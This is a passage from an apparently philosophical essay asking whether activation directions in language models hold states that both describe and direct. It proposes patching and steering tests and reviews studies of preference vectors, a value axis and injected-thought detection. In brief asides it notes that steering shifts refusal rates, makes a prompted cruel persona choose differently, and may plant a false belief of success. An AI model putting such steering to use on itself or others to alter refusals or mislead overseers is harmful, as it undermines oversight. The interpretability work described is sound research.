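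Millikan has replied that Artiga misunderstands her position and omits central features of it that are incompatible with the argument. The argument may fail at the third premise, because Millikan counts a state as directive only if it is supposed to bring about the condition that satisfies it. The belief about the umbrella may help someone to stay dry, or to work out that Susan has returned the umbrella, but it is implausible that either outcome satisfies the belief.

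If Artiga's argument succeeded and we kept Millikan's theory, every belief would have both kinds of content, so finding a state with both would not distinguish it from an ordinary belief.

The philosopher Mark Bauer defends double-sided representations without relying on Millikan's theory. He thinks we need them to explain how simple organisms adapt their behaviour to their surroundings without reasoning about what to do. He says that if her theory can't accommodate them, this is a problem for the theory. But he doubts that they explain much in more complex animals or in human thought and language, and regards them as borderline representations at best. His defence therefore gives little support to the idea that people have besires.

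### Moral judgements as descriptions and instructions

Sinclair thinks that human moral judgements are double-sided, much as the hen's call is. Like several other philosophers, he assumes that people evolved the ability to make moral judgements because it helps groups cooperate in ways that benefit everyone involved. A judgement that something is wrong therefore has the function of getting people to stop doing it, to disapprove of it, and to disapprove of anyone who doesn't. On Sinclair's account, this function gives the judgement its directive content.

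Sinclair thinks a moral judgement also has descriptive content. A group that needs to agree quickly about sex could decide to judge wrong whatever Anna judges wrong. If Anna thinks all sex is wrong, the group will be perfectly coordinated, but many of its members will be frustrated and its population will fall sharply. Moral judgements serve their purpose only if they pick out actions that really do harm cooperation. Sinclair concludes that someone who judges an action wrong is, roughly, describing it as part of a pattern that is bad for everyone and telling people to stop it.

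Even if this is correct, the description isn't quite the one besire theorists wanted, because someone could agree that an action is bad for cooperation and still wonder whether it is wrong. Sinclair accepts this, and says his argument so far doesn't settle whether moral judgements also describe moral facts.

The argument that the two contents belong to a single state is less convincing. Sinclair asks us to assume that a moral judgement leads directly to action, without first producing a belief that then combines with a desire to behave well. That assumption is reasonable for chicks, but listlessness calls it into question in people. People also reason from moral judgements that they can't act on. A historian who judges that a past massacre was wrong can't stop it, but may conclude that the general who ordered it doesn't deserve his statue. Moral judgement could still function to coordinate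 behaviour, but in many people it may do so through a belief and a separate desire.

### Four meanings of "both"

The claim that someone's mind has both fits could mean at least four things:

- One state has two contents. The hen's call says that there is food and tells the chicks to come.
- One state has one content, which its owner uses in two ways. On Millikan's account, an intention to go to Paris on Friday is both a plan and a prediction.
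- Two states always occur together. Touching a hot pan might always produce both a belief that it is hot and a desire to let go, without either causing the other.
- A belief reliably causes a desire. Law's example is the belief that the building is on fire, which immediately makes people want to warn others and leave.

A besire would have to be a single state, with either two contents or one content and two uses. Two states don't become one by always occurring together, just as a heart and kidneys are different organs even if every animal with one has the other. Zangwill similarly says that a besire can't be a mere sum of a belief and a desire that could each exist alone. Hume's followers can accept that some beliefs cause desires very reliably, and even that people find it very hard to prevent this. They deny only that the belief could itself function as the desire.

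Smith's argument rules out at most a state that has both fits towards the same content and responds in opposite ways to the same perception. It doesn't rule out the hen's call, or probably intentions. For human moral judgement, the evidence from listlessness best supports the view that a belief usually causes a desire. A typical person who thinks that helping is right soon wants to help, but depression can remove the desire without changing the belief. The evidence is weaker for people who have never been listless, and they may still have a besire, a single state with both fits.

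In a neural network, the coordinate along a single vector could be one state with two contents, or one state with a single content that later layers use in two ways. It couldn't be two states, but it could easily seem to have both fits if two states always occur together. Suppose a belief adds (1, 0) to an activation and a desire that always accompanies it adds (0, 1). The difference between the average activations with and without them is (1, 1), so researchers could detect both states with that one vector and change both by steering with it. If the belief instead causes the desire, the vector may represent only the belief, with the desire along another direction or at a later layer. Steering with the vector would then change the network's behavior by changing the belief, much as telling people that the building is on fire makes them want to leave.

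## How to test a single direction for both fits

To tell whether a vector captures one state with both fits or two states that usually occur together, a researcher has to compare the effects of changing the activation's coordinate along that vector through evidence with the effects of changing it directly.

Suppose the clinic's agent has to order ibuprofen from one of two suppliers, Hale and Marsh. After the agent reads a good report on Hale, its coordinate z along some vector v is high. z might have the descriptive content p, that Hale is a good supplier, or the directive content q, that the agent orders from Hale. If z has both, it is a double state of the kind Smith's argument does not rule out, because p and q are different contents.

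### What each kind of state predicts

If z has both fits, it should fall when the agent reads instead that Hale's last five deliveries came late, which is evidence against p. It should stay high when the agent learns that its order hasn't gone through, because q still isn't the case. The stated cause should be the clinic's internet connection, since a fault at Hale's end would also be evidence against p. The report of late deliveries should also change the agent's choice by lowering z, not by some other route.

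To test the route, the researcher has to create two combinations that don't normally occur. Let L(report, z) be the log-odds of ordering from Hale, meaning the natural logarithm of the probability of Hale divided by the probability of Marsh. The coordinate normally has the value z₊ after the good report and z₋ after the bad one. If the report affects the choice only through z, then

L(good, z₋) = L(bad, z₋)

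L(bad, z₊) = L(good, z₊).

Under the first line, if the agent reads the good report but the researcher lowers z, the agent should turn against Hale as much as if it had read the bad one. Under the second, if the agent reads the bad report and the researcher restores z, the agent should prefer Hale again.

An ordinary belief could pass all of these tests. If z is only a belief that Hale is good, and the agent has a separate goal of using good suppliers, the bad report will lower z, the broken connection won't, and the choice will depend on z. The researcher therefore needs two more tests.

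One test is to change z and then ask the agent whether Hale is reliable. The answer should change if z has the content p, but it needn't if z is only a desire. The other test is to reverse the goal. Suppose the nurse wants to try out the clinic's complaints procedure and asks the agent to place a small order with the *worse* supplier. A belief that Hale is good should now make the agent avoid Hale, whereas an instruction to order from Hale should still push it towards Hale.

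| Test | Belief that p | Desire that q | Double state | Linked pair, with z a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad report on Hale | z falls | z stays high | z falls | z falls, perhaps only partway |
| Order not yet through | z stays high | z stays high | z stays high | z stays high |
| Researcher lowers z: choice | Changes as after the bad report | Turns against Hale, though the report left z alone | Changes as after the bad report | Changes more or less than after the bad report |
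| Researcher lowers z: answer about Hale | Changes as after the bad report | Stays the same | Changes as after the bad report | Changes more or less than after the bad report |
| Goal reversed, researcher raises z | Hale less likely | Hale more likely | Hale more likely | Depends on which state drives the choice |

All four predict the same result when the order has not been placed. That test is meant to rule out a belief that the order has gone through, since such a belief would disappear in that case.

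The desire in the table is like a craving in that it doesn't depend on any view about Hale's quality. A desire that came from believing Hale is good would weaken after the bad report, but it would be half of a linked pair. If z captured only that half, changing z would change the agent's choice but not its answer about Hale. The refusal direction seems to be an example of this, although Zhao and colleagues point out that researchers had often assumed it also represented harmfulness.

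If raising z reliably makes the agent avoid Hale when the goal is reversed, the agent is combining a fact with a separate goal, as it would with an ordinary belief. A defender of double states could object that the network may block the push towards Hale when the goal is unusual, much as people can override a habit. But raising z would then have little effect, rather than making the agent avoid Hale.

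Comparing the effects of steering and evidence on behaviour isn't enough to show that steering changes a belief. Bigelow and colleagues found that the two effects add up in log-odds in Llama-3.1-8B, so a given amount of steering has the same effect as a given amount of evidence. Their model's predictions for held-out data correlated with the network's responses at 0.98. We would expect the effects to add if steering changed a belief, but they could also add if steering changed a separate inclination.

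### Two states that look like one

A small example shows how these tests can expose a mixture of two states. Suppose an activation has two numbers, a and b, where a tracks how good Hale seems. Later layers use only b, and the model orders from Hale when b is positive and from Marsh when it is negative. In all the examples the researcher collects, a and b are either both 1 or both −1.

The two average activations are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so their difference, scaled to length 1, is v = (0.71, 0.71). The coordinate along v is 1.41 when Hale seems good and −1.41 when Hale seems bad, so it tracks value perfectly. Subtracting 2.83v from (1, 1) gives (−1, −1) and changes the choice to Marsh, so v also steers the choice perfectly.

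Now a bad report lowers a from 1 to −1 but leaves b unchanged, perhaps because the agent has learned to stay with its usual supplier.

| Situation | (a, b) | z | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bad report | (1, 1) | 1.41 | Hale |
| After the bad report | (−1, 1) | 0 | Hale |
| Good report, researcher lowers z to 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | Indifferent |
| Bad report, researcher restores z | (0, 2) | 1.41 | Hale, more strongly than before |

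The bad report and the researcher lower z by the same amount, but the agent still orders from Hale in one case and has no preference in the other. If z were a single state connecting the report to the choice, both drops in z would have had the same effect.

In a real network, a mismatch like this would show only that z isn't the whole connection. To show that there are two states, the researcher would have to find a way to move them apart. Adding (1, −1) does that here. It is at right angles to v, so z doesn't change, but a goes up and b goes down.

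The mismatch appeared only because the report changed a but not b. If the next layer copied a into b, the activation there would be (−1, −1), and a researcher who looked only at that layer would miss the mismatch because the two numbers would agree again. Running the test at several layers is therefore worthwhile, since a belief that causes a desire should change before the desire does.

### Swapping, removing and measuring

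To lower z exactly as far as the bad report does, the researcher can swap the coordinate between two runs. They run the agent on the good report and save the activation x at one layer and token, then do the same with the bad report and save x′. They then run the good report again, but replace x with

x + (v · x′ − v · x)v.

The coordinate along v now has its value from the bad run, and everything at right angles to v has its value from the good run. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) discuss this method, which they call subspace activation patching. Its advantage over ordinary steering is that it moves the coordinate no further than the evidence would have.

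The researcher should also try the opposite swap, which keeps the coordinate and replaces everything else. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) did both in a study of whether Gemma3-27B can tell when someone has tampered with its activations. The researchers added vectors for 500 concepts, such as "bread", and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. It noticed some concepts much more often than others, so they took the mean difference between the vectors it often noticed and those it rarely noticed. They then swapped parts of the vectors between the two groups:

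| Part swapped | Often noticed | Rarely noticed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1% | 8.8% |
| Coordinate along the mean difference | 39.0% | 34.2% |
| Everything else | 44.4% | 32.8% |

If the direction accounted for the whole difference, the first swap would have lowered detection from 66.1 to 8.8 per cent and the second would have had no effect. Instead, the first swap accounted for 27.1 of those 57.3 points, a little under half, and the second for nearly as much. The direction is therefore only part of what makes a concept noticeable.

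Removing a direction tests whether the network depends on it. When Gilg and colleagues removed their preference direction from Gemma-3-27B, 98 to 99 per cent of its choices stayed the same, even at the layer where steering had worked best. They suggest that the choice also depends on many other directions, enough that removing this one makes little difference. A network can keep a desire after losing one of several copies of it, so a weak result from removal doesn't show that a direction lacks directive content.

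Strangely, removing a random direction changed more of the choices. One possible reason is that removal sets a coordinate to zero, which may be far from its usual value, in the way that 0°C is far from normal room temperature. Setting the coordinate to its average instead would be a gentler test.

The swaps also show how much of an effect passes through z. Suppose the bad report lowers the log-odds of choosing Hale from 2 to −1, a fall of 3. Lowering z in the good run takes them from 2 to −0.7, so the share that passes through z is

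2.7 / 3 = 90 per cent.

Restoring z in the bad run might raise them from −1 to only 1.1, which gives a share of 70 per cent. The two figures can differ because the effect of z may depend on what else the agent has read. In the two-number network, the bad report didn't change the choice, so the share is undefined and the researcher should report the effects themselves.

Percentages can also make a small change look large. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) give the example of lowering the probability of the preferred answer from 0.505 to 0.5025. This removes about half of its lead in log-odds, but the model still gives the same answer. They prefer to count how often the output changes as predicted. Makelov and colleagues had defended the log-odds measure, arguing that networks often send the same signal through several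 components, each of which may be too weak to change the answer alone. Both points are right, so it makes sense to report both measures.

### Effects that only appear under intervention

A swap can also produce an effect that the network never has by itself. Makelov and colleagues show this with a network that copies its input. An input of x gives the activation (x, 0, x), and the output is

(0 × first number) + (2 × second number) + (1 × third number) = x.

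The output doesn't depend on the first number, and the second is 0 in every normal run, so the output equals the third. If we take v = (0.71, 0.71, 0) and swap the coordinate from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, the activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then (2 × 2) + 1 = 5, the same as for input 5. The coordinates differ between the runs because of the first number, but the swap changes the output by making the second number nonzero.

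Such a direction gets a perfect score, which is a serious problem for the protocol. Restoring the coordinate in the run with input 5 brings the output back to 1, so by either measure 100 per cent of the effect passes through it. A vector could therefore seem to carry evidence to a choice even if the network never used it that way.

Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John hands something to someone, the model correctly predicts "Mary", partly by using information about which name came first. The researchers trained vectors so that swapping coordinates along them between sentences with the names in opposite orders would change the model's answer. The table shows how much of the correct name's lead in log-odds each swap removed. A figure above 100 per cent means that the wrong name was ahead on average.

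| Part swapped | Inside the layer 8 perceptron | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later computation reads | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three swaps had similar effects. In the perceptron, most of the effect disappeared when the researchers left out the part of the vector that doesn't affect later computation. Swapping the perceptron's whole activation made the model slightly more confident in the right answer. The researchers found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the perceptron's weights with random numbers, so the effect can hardly depend on anything the perceptron learned. They recommend working in the residual stream instead.

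Wu and colleagues object that a check that leaves out the ignored part can reject a good direction. In the copying network, the third number carries the signal, but its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into an ignored part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a part that affects the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2). A swap along the second part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, but only because that part is shorter than length 1. If it is rescaled to length 1, the swap gives 5. The misleading direction then passes too, because the part of it that affects the output rescales to the same vector, so the check can't tell the two directions apart in this network.

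Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion". They think such directions reflect facts about how the network represents things, and that there is more than one way to describe how the copying network copies its input. Makelov and colleagues had already accepted that rotating the axes of their small network would make the misleading direction the one that carries the signal. But they argued that attention heads and perceptrons have different functions in real models, so mixing their activations would give a less principled explanation.

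On a functional account, a direction's fit depends on what the network does when nobody intervenes. If a direction affects choices only after a researcher has altered it, training can't have kept it for its effect on choices, so it is a poor candidate for world-to-mind fit.

A test that rejects any activations the copying network's inputs can't produce would catch (3, 2, 1), but it would also reject (1, 0, 5), the result of a swap along the third number. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) separates departures from a network's normal activations into harmless and harmful ones. By its reasoning, (1, 0, 5) is harmless because only its first number is unusual and the output ignores that number, whereas (3, 2, 1) is harmful because it switches on a normally inactive pathway.

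They also show that a mean difference can do this, so it isn't always a safe displacement. In their example, one unit switches on only when the first two of an activation's four numbers add up to more than the last two. No natural activation in either class switches it on. But adding the mean difference to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which does, and the unit then changes the network's decision by itself.

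*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, checks how far an altered activation is from the average, in standard deviations and allowing for correlations between the activation's numbers. It flags distances above 2, and treats a flagged activation as harmful if the alteration produced at least a tenth of the original difference in output. The threshold of 2 would need raising for a whole activation, because ordinary activations with thousands of numbers are usually much further than that from the average. The check can also miss gaps in the data. In the two-number network, (0, 0) is the average of the researcher's examples, but none of them is near it.

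Strong steering makes all of these problems more likely. Grant and colleagues point out that some experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15. When Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma on harmful requests by up to 5 per cent of the activation's typical length, at most 4 per cent of its replies were incoherent. The share of incoherent replies rose to 11 per cent at a steering strength of 7 per cent, and to 97 per cent at a strength of 10 per cent.

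The model may also react to the interference itself. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the researchers took pairs of concepts that Gemma often noticed and added the difference between their vectors in one direction, then in the other. In 23.3 per cent of pairs, the model reported an injected thought both times. No coordinate can rise both times, so the value of a single coordinate can't explain the reports. A researcher who tests z should likewise push it both ways, and be suspicious if the agent changes supplier both times.

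### Whether a finer split is always possible

Even if z passes every test, it could still combine two states that none of the tests separated. In the two-number network, a researcher whose reports always moved a and b together would never have seen a mismatch. No finite set of tests can rule this out, because two numbers that have agreed so far could disagree in the next run. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes that exhaustive testing is often impractical, so researchers estimate an explanation's accuracy from randomly sampled inputs.

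Gilg and colleagues found an effect that split in two when they changed the context. They took Gemma's whole activation at the token that ends the user's message, while it was choosing between two tasks. When they put this activation into a run with the same tasks in the opposite order, the choice flipped about 84 per cent of the time. When they also replaced both tasks with unrelated ones, it still flipped about 31 per cent of the time. The activation therefore seems to have carried both a preference for a position in the list and a preference for a particular task, although the original pairs alone would have shown only one strong effect.

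But researchers can also inspect the network's weights. If the agent's answer about Hale and its choice always change together across runs, they may depend on one direction or on two directions that always change together. The runs alone can't distinguish these cases. A researcher can look for the components that produce the answer and those that produce the choice, and check whether they read the same direction. If they read different directions, the researcher can look for inputs that separate them. If they read only the same one, there are no separate directions to find at that layer. In a large model, thousands of components may contribute and their effects may not simply add up, so this search would not amount to a proof.

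However, if only an artificial intervention, and no input the agent could meet, can separate a from b, there is little reason to count them as two states. A split that ordinary inputs can produce would count against a double state. For refusal, for example, Zhao and colleagues found that a model may internally represent an instruction as harmless and still refuse it.

Researchers also haven't agreed how large an effect must be to justify speaking of one state. Wu and colleagues consider an intervention a failure when about 4 per cent of outputs change as predicted, and they cite figures of around 85 per cent from their own work as a success. If z carries more than half of an effect, it is reasonable to call it the main route. To be one state with both fits, z should carry nearly all of the bad report's effect both on the choice and on what the agent says about Hale. Any remaining effect should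 be no larger than the changes that random directions produce. If z carried 90 per cent of the effect on the choice but 10 per cent of the effect on what the agent says, it would probably be the desire in a linked pair.

An average share of 90 per cent could mean that z carries nine tenths of the effect in every run, or that it carries all of the effect in nine runs out of ten and none in the tenth. The second pattern would suggest that another state produces the effect in some contexts. Braun notes that steering even has the opposite of the intended effect on some inputs, so a researcher should examine the exceptions before concluding that z is a single state.

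## The preference vector and the value axis put to the test

Gilg and colleagues' preference vector is the most promising candidate for having both directions of fit, because it can predict and change a model's choices. The value axis is a direction that seems to track how well a model's own work is going. It has a clearer standard of error than the preference vector but less influence on the model's choices.

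### Measuring what a model prefers

Gilg and colleagues repeatedly showed a model two tasks and let it complete whichever it chose. Their 6,000 tasks came from five public collections and included everyday requests to a chatbot, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They then gave each task a utility, μ, which is higher the more readily the model chooses the task. An earlier report of the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, gives the formula:

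P(model chooses A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

Here Φ is the function that turns a difference in utility into a probability using the normal distribution. Equal utilities give 50 per cent, a difference of 1 gives 84 per cent and a difference of 2 gives 98 per cent. Only differences matter, so a utility of 3 means that the model likes a task more than one with a utility of 2, but not necessarily that it likes either.

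The researchers next gave the model each task on its own and trained a linear probe to predict the task's utility from the activation at the token that ends the user's message. They fitted the probe on 4,000 tasks, used 1,000 to tune it and tested it on the other 1,000. Predicted and measured utilities correlated at 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in Qwen-3.5-122B.

The probe doesn't seem to do this just by recognising topics, as it could if the model liked mathematics and disliked essays. When the researchers trained it on 13 topics and tested it on a fourteenth, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87. A probe that used another model's summary of each task's text did worse. Leaving out the collection of harmful requests hardly changed the vector (the cosine between the old and new versions was 0.96), so it isn't just a detector of requests that the model would refuse.

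Gilg and colleagues call a representation evaluative if it predicts what the model prefers across tasks and contexts, if its response to a task changes when the model's evaluation of that task changes, and if steering with it changes what the model chooses.

To test whether the response changes with the evaluation, they added sentences like "You adore cheese" to the prompt. For tasks about the topic of the added sentence, changes in the probe's score correlated at 0.95 with changes in the model's choices. They also gave Gemma a ten-sentence biography to adopt and varied only one sentence, which made the character either fascinated or bored by a particular topic. In 36 of 40 comparisons, this change affected the task about that topic more than any of the other 49 tasks.

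The researchers steered Gemma by adding the vector to the activations at one task's tokens and subtracting it at the other's. At a strength of 6 per cent of the activation's typical length, Gemma chose the task with the added vector about 99 per cent of the time. Swapping the signs reduced this to about 1 per cent, and random vectors of the same size had no effect. Every pair appeared in both orders, so a bias towards the first task can't explain the result. The researchers chose the 6 per cent strength after seeing the results, so these figures are something of a best case.

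Steering only one of the two tasks had about half the effect. If both tasks were harmless, subtracting the vector from one could stop the model from ever choosing it, but adding the vector made the model only slightly more likely to choose it. The researchers suggest that the model already valued most of these tasks highly. Steering with the vector also affected how often the model refused requests.

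### The same vector in other characters

Changing the model's persona can reverse which tasks the probe scores higher. Gilg and colleagues paired each of 500 harmful tasks with a harmless task on the same topic. For each task, they supplied a reply that carried it out, as though the model had written it, and read the probe's score at the end of the reply. On average, harmful tasks scored 4.52 lower than harmless ones for the ordinary assistant, but 1.15 higher when a prompt told Gemma to be a character who enjoys cruelty.

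The text-based probe received the same conversations, including the prompt about cruelty, and its gap shrank from −3.23 to −1.01 but did not reverse. The wording therefore doesn't easily explain the reversal in Gemma.

The preference probe also separated true statements from false ones without being trained to. In Gemma, true statements scored 1.9 standard deviations higher than false ones on average, but 1.84 lower when the prompt described the model as a compulsive liar. This reversal is weaker evidence than the one for harmful tasks, because the text-based probe's scores for true and false statements also reversed when the model was prompted to lie.

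The reversal for harmful tasks was clear only in Gemma, and only at the end of the reply. At the end of the user's message, and at both positions in Qwen, the gap shrank towards zero without changing sign.

The cruel character is a good test of whether the vector still represents what the ordinary assistant would like when the model is playing someone else. The character's utilities correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's, so a probe that captured only the assistant's preferences should have done about that badly at predicting the character's choices. The correlation was 0.24. The researchers also trained probes on seven personas, including the assistant, and tested each on the other six. All 42 combinations beat the corresponding baseline.

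A correlation of 0.24 is not high, and the personas share only part of whatever the probes detect. An earlier abstract by Gilg and colleagues described the representation as "largely shared across personas", whereas the current paper claims only that some information transfers. When the researchers trained a sadistic character into Qwen's weights instead of describing it in a prompt, a probe for the assistant's preferences was almost useless for predicting the character's (a correlation of −0.10).

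Steering with the assistant's vector worked on all six other personas in Gemma, moving the rate at which they chose the steered task from about 5 to 95 per cent on average. It could even make the cruel character choose harmless tasks it was prompted to despise, so the vector doesn't simply make the model follow its persona prompt more closely.

On open-ended questions, where the model had no tasks to choose between, steering raised a judge's ratings of the cruel character's evilness from 3.1 to 4.9, while the ordinary assistant's stayed at about 1. If a high coordinate has directive content, it is probably something like "go for this", where the text supplies the "this". A high coordinate would then meet Ward's condition only in part. It can produce very different behaviour in different circumstances, but the behaviours may have no outcome in common beyond the character getting its way.

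### What the vector could be wrong about

The coordinate could accurately predict choices without being meant to match them, just as a shopping list can predict purchases. It has mind-to-world fit only if there is something it could misrepresent.

A vector could meet all three of Gilg and colleagues' conditions whether it describes something as good or is an instruction to pursue it. Butlin discusses similar conditions for pleasant and unpleasant experiences in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*. Such a state should track how good or bad something is and motivate actions that make sense given that evaluation, such as approaching or avoiding it. This excludes a mere habit of turning left at a certain junction. But Butlin deliberately leaves open whether the experience is a description or an instruction.

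The coordinate could be a forecast of what the model will write about. A reader of the earlier report suggested that the probe might detect the likely focus of the answer. The reply was that the probe is applied to one task at a time, with no alternative in the prompt. That rules out a forecast of which of two tasks the model will choose, but each prompt still asks the model to do the task, so the coordinate could be a forecast of how willingly the model will do it.

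The coordinate might instead represent the task as good. It would then be badly wrong whenever the model played the cruel character, since harmful tasks don't become good when a different character is speaking. A more charitable reading is that the coordinate represents the task as good by the current character's standards, which would make it right in both cases.

On that reading, the coordinate could misrepresent the character or the task. One of the study's personas is a mathematician who loves proofs and hates creative writing. Suppose a task begins "Prove that" but turns out to ask for a love poem. A high coordinate after the first two words would misrepresent the task and should fall by the end. But a desire to do the task would also fall once the model read the rest. A better test would follow the joint protocol, changing the coordinate directly and asking the model whether the mathematician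 would enjoy the task.

The earlier report describes an experiment that comes close to this. Steering at the tasks' tokens shifted Gemma's choices by about 17 per cent but had no noticeable effect when the model rated single tasks. If the coordinate at those tokens described how good a task was, both the choices and the ratings should have changed. Steering at the token just before the reply did raise the ratings in two of three answer formats. The earlier report used much weaker steering than the later paper, so stronger steering at the task's tokens might affect the ratings too.

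The remaining possibility is that the coordinate tracks the model's own preference. People can be wrong about what they prefer, as when someone believes they like opera and then finds at a performance that they don't. The belief is false because it doesn't match the person's preference, which is separate from it. The preference itself doesn't have to match anything, so if the coordinate *is* the preference, its agreement with the model's choices is not a fit to the world.

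The coordinate could have mind-to-world fit if it recorded an evaluation that the network makes elsewhere. Gemma's choices barely changed when the researchers removed the direction. We would expect this if the coordinate were only a record, but also if it were one of several copies of a desire.

Researchers could look for cases in which the coordinate favours one task and the model chooses the other. If the coordinate is a mistaken record, it should change to match the choice at later tokens, whereas a preference might stay the same, just as people who decide against cake often still want it. Gilg and colleagues don't report this comparison. There is good reason to think the preference vector influences choice, but until someone makes the comparison, it remains unsettled whether a mismatch with the choice would make the vector wrong.

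### Where the vector reads and where it steers

The evidence for reading and the evidence for steering come from different layers and token positions. Probes generalised best at layer 32, and the reversal for harmful tasks comes from that layer's probe at the end of the model's reply. Steering worked best at layer 23, on the task tokens in the user's message, and its effect collapsed above layer 35.

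Gilg and colleagues mostly indicate that the steering vector came from a probe trained at layer 23, although in one footnote they attribute it to layer 32. If it came from layer 23, the vector that controlled the choices differs from the one whose scores reversed for the cruel character. The difference could matter because probes from layers 2 to 17 are almost at right angles to probes from layers 29 to 59, and layer 23 lies between the two groups.

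This doesn't undermine the basic result. The probe at the steered layer also predicted utilities at about 0.87, so a single vector probably predicts and changes Gemma's choices. But it hasn't yet been shown that this vector's readings follow the persona in the same way. The earlier report steered with a probe from layer 31, which may be one reason its effect was so much smaller, although it also used pairs of tasks that the model was already undecided between.

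Similar gaps exist for other properties. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B handles conflicting instructions from the system prompt and the user, such as whether to use bullets or numbers. The direction that best separated the two outcomes was a mean difference, but steering with it raised the rate of following the system prompt only from 13 to 16 per cent. Steering with an average of four probes raised it to 53 per cent. A mean difference is often, but not always, better for steering.

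In Qwen-3.5-122B, the gap between reading and steering was much larger. The probe predicted utilities better than it did in Gemma, but steering changed the probability of a choice by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. So far, Qwen's preference vector has passed only the test for reading. The trial was small, with ten pairs of tasks at six layers, but making the push up to 40 times stronger at the most promising layer didn't help much. Qwen sends each token through only some of its components, which may make it harder to steer with one vector.

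Even in Gemma, the preference vector isn't the only direction that predicts preferences. The researchers removed it from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the process. The new probes, all at right angles to the original, predicted utilities almost as well for familiar kinds of task. Only the original generalised well to new topics, but the second direction predicted the preferences of different personas nearly as well as the original, with a typical correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.58. If Gemma has a state that evaluates tasks, the preference vector is probably only one of the directions that make it up.

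### The value axis

In reinforcement learning, the value of a situation is how much reward a system can expect from that point on. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for something similar in Qwen3-8B. They used 300 conversations written by Claude Opus 4.6 in which a model has to guess a hidden rule. The model rewrites a paragraph, and the user answers +1 if the new version follows the rule and −1 if it doesn't. At some point the model works out the rule, and from then on its first rewrite of each paragraph follows it.

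In each conversation, the researchers used the first paragraph after this discovery. If the rule is to include a dash, the paragraph might be "I had soup – and it was delicious." They took the average activation over the words after the dash and subtracted the average over the words before it. The value axis is this difference averaged over all the conversations. It points from activations before the model has satisfied the rule to activations just after.

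Words after the dash also come later in the paragraph, so the axis could partly represent position, which makes the tests on other tasks important. Jiang and colleagues first had the model attempt 455 competition mathematics questions and asked whether it thought its answers were correct. The coordinate was higher at "yes" than at "no". When they asked whether the answer was *incorrect*, the coordinate was higher at "no", so the axis doesn't represent a readiness to say yes, which was one explanation for the Valence-Assent Axis. The coordinate just before the reply also distinguished fairly well between answers the model was confident about and answers it doubted.

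The coordinate also dropped just before the model backtracked, with words like "Wait" or "Actually". Steering changed all of these behaviours:

- Raising the coordinate made the model more likely to say that its answer was correct and less likely to backtrack.
- Lowering it made the model less confident and more likely to change course.
- On programming problems, raising it led to shorter solutions with fewer comments, while lowering it led to long, rambling explanations.

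A false belief that things were going well would have much the same effects. If a friend wrongly tells a student that their answer is right, the student will stop checking it. *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* raises the worry that steering along a closely related axis may make a model falsely believe it has succeeded.

Unlike the preference vector, the value axis can be checked against an outside standard, which is whether the model succeeds. A high coordinate with a wrong answer is an error, whatever character the model is playing. The evidence that the axis tracks success, and not just confidence, is mixed. On 225 programming problems, correct solutions tended to have higher coordinates than damaged ones. But replacing variable names with single letters, which doesn't stop a program from working, produced a clearer difference than introducing real bugs.

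The coordinate may represent how normal the code looks, or it may represent success but sometimes be wrong because the model judges code partly by its appearance. To find out which, a researcher could let the model run the renamed program and see it pass every test. The coordinate should then rise again if it represents success, but stay low if it represents how normal the code looks.

Research on a similar axis supports the connection with success. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, trained models to navigate mazes in which one emoji earned a reward and another a punishment. They then built vectors from the rewarded and punished runs. According to *How's it going?*, a summary of the paper, the resulting axis distinguished correct from incorrect answers to mathematics and general-knowledge questions,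 even among answers that the model was about equally confident in. The emoji didn't suggest success or failure before training, so training seems to have linked the rewards to an axis that the models already had.

Jiang and colleagues also found a way to raise the coordinate without improving the model's work. They trained 50 copies of Qwen to choose a particular word from a list, such as "keyboard". The favoured word had the highest coordinate of the options 21 per cent of the time before training and 36 per cent afterwards. They then asked some of these copies to use their favourite word in variable names. The copies wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, much as under steering. Asking them to use other words had little effect.

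This could be a naturally occurring error, in which the model becomes too sure of its code because it has just written "keyboard". The case would be more convincing if the researchers had reset the coordinate to its usual value and the comments had returned. But using the word might have become one of the model's goals. The coordinate would then have correctly registered progress towards that goal, and the mistake would be letting it affect the comments.

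The axis could also have directive content, such as "carry on like this". If it both represented that things are going well and directed the model to continue, it would be much like the hen's call. To test for this, a researcher could ask the model to add a comment to every line it is *sure* is correct. Raising the coordinate should now lead to more comments if it is a belief about success, but still to fewer if it is an instruction to get on with the job.

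The value axis doesn't seem to make the model choose things. Jiang and colleagues gave the unmodified model a list of words and steered along the axis at the tokens of one word in the user's message. The model didn't choose that word more often, and strong steering in either direction made the model choose it less often. Steering along a second vector, which contrasted paragraphs before and after the user's first approval, raised the rate from 38 to 44 per cent. Training a model to like a word also raised the word's position on this second vector in the user's message, but hardly changed its position on the value axis.

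The researchers conclude that the value axis tracks the model's confidence in its own attempt, not how desirable an option is. A word on a list the model didn't write isn't yet part of its attempt. This makes the axis a poor candidate for a desire for particular outcomes, but it could still be a signal to persist.

### Emotion concepts and valence

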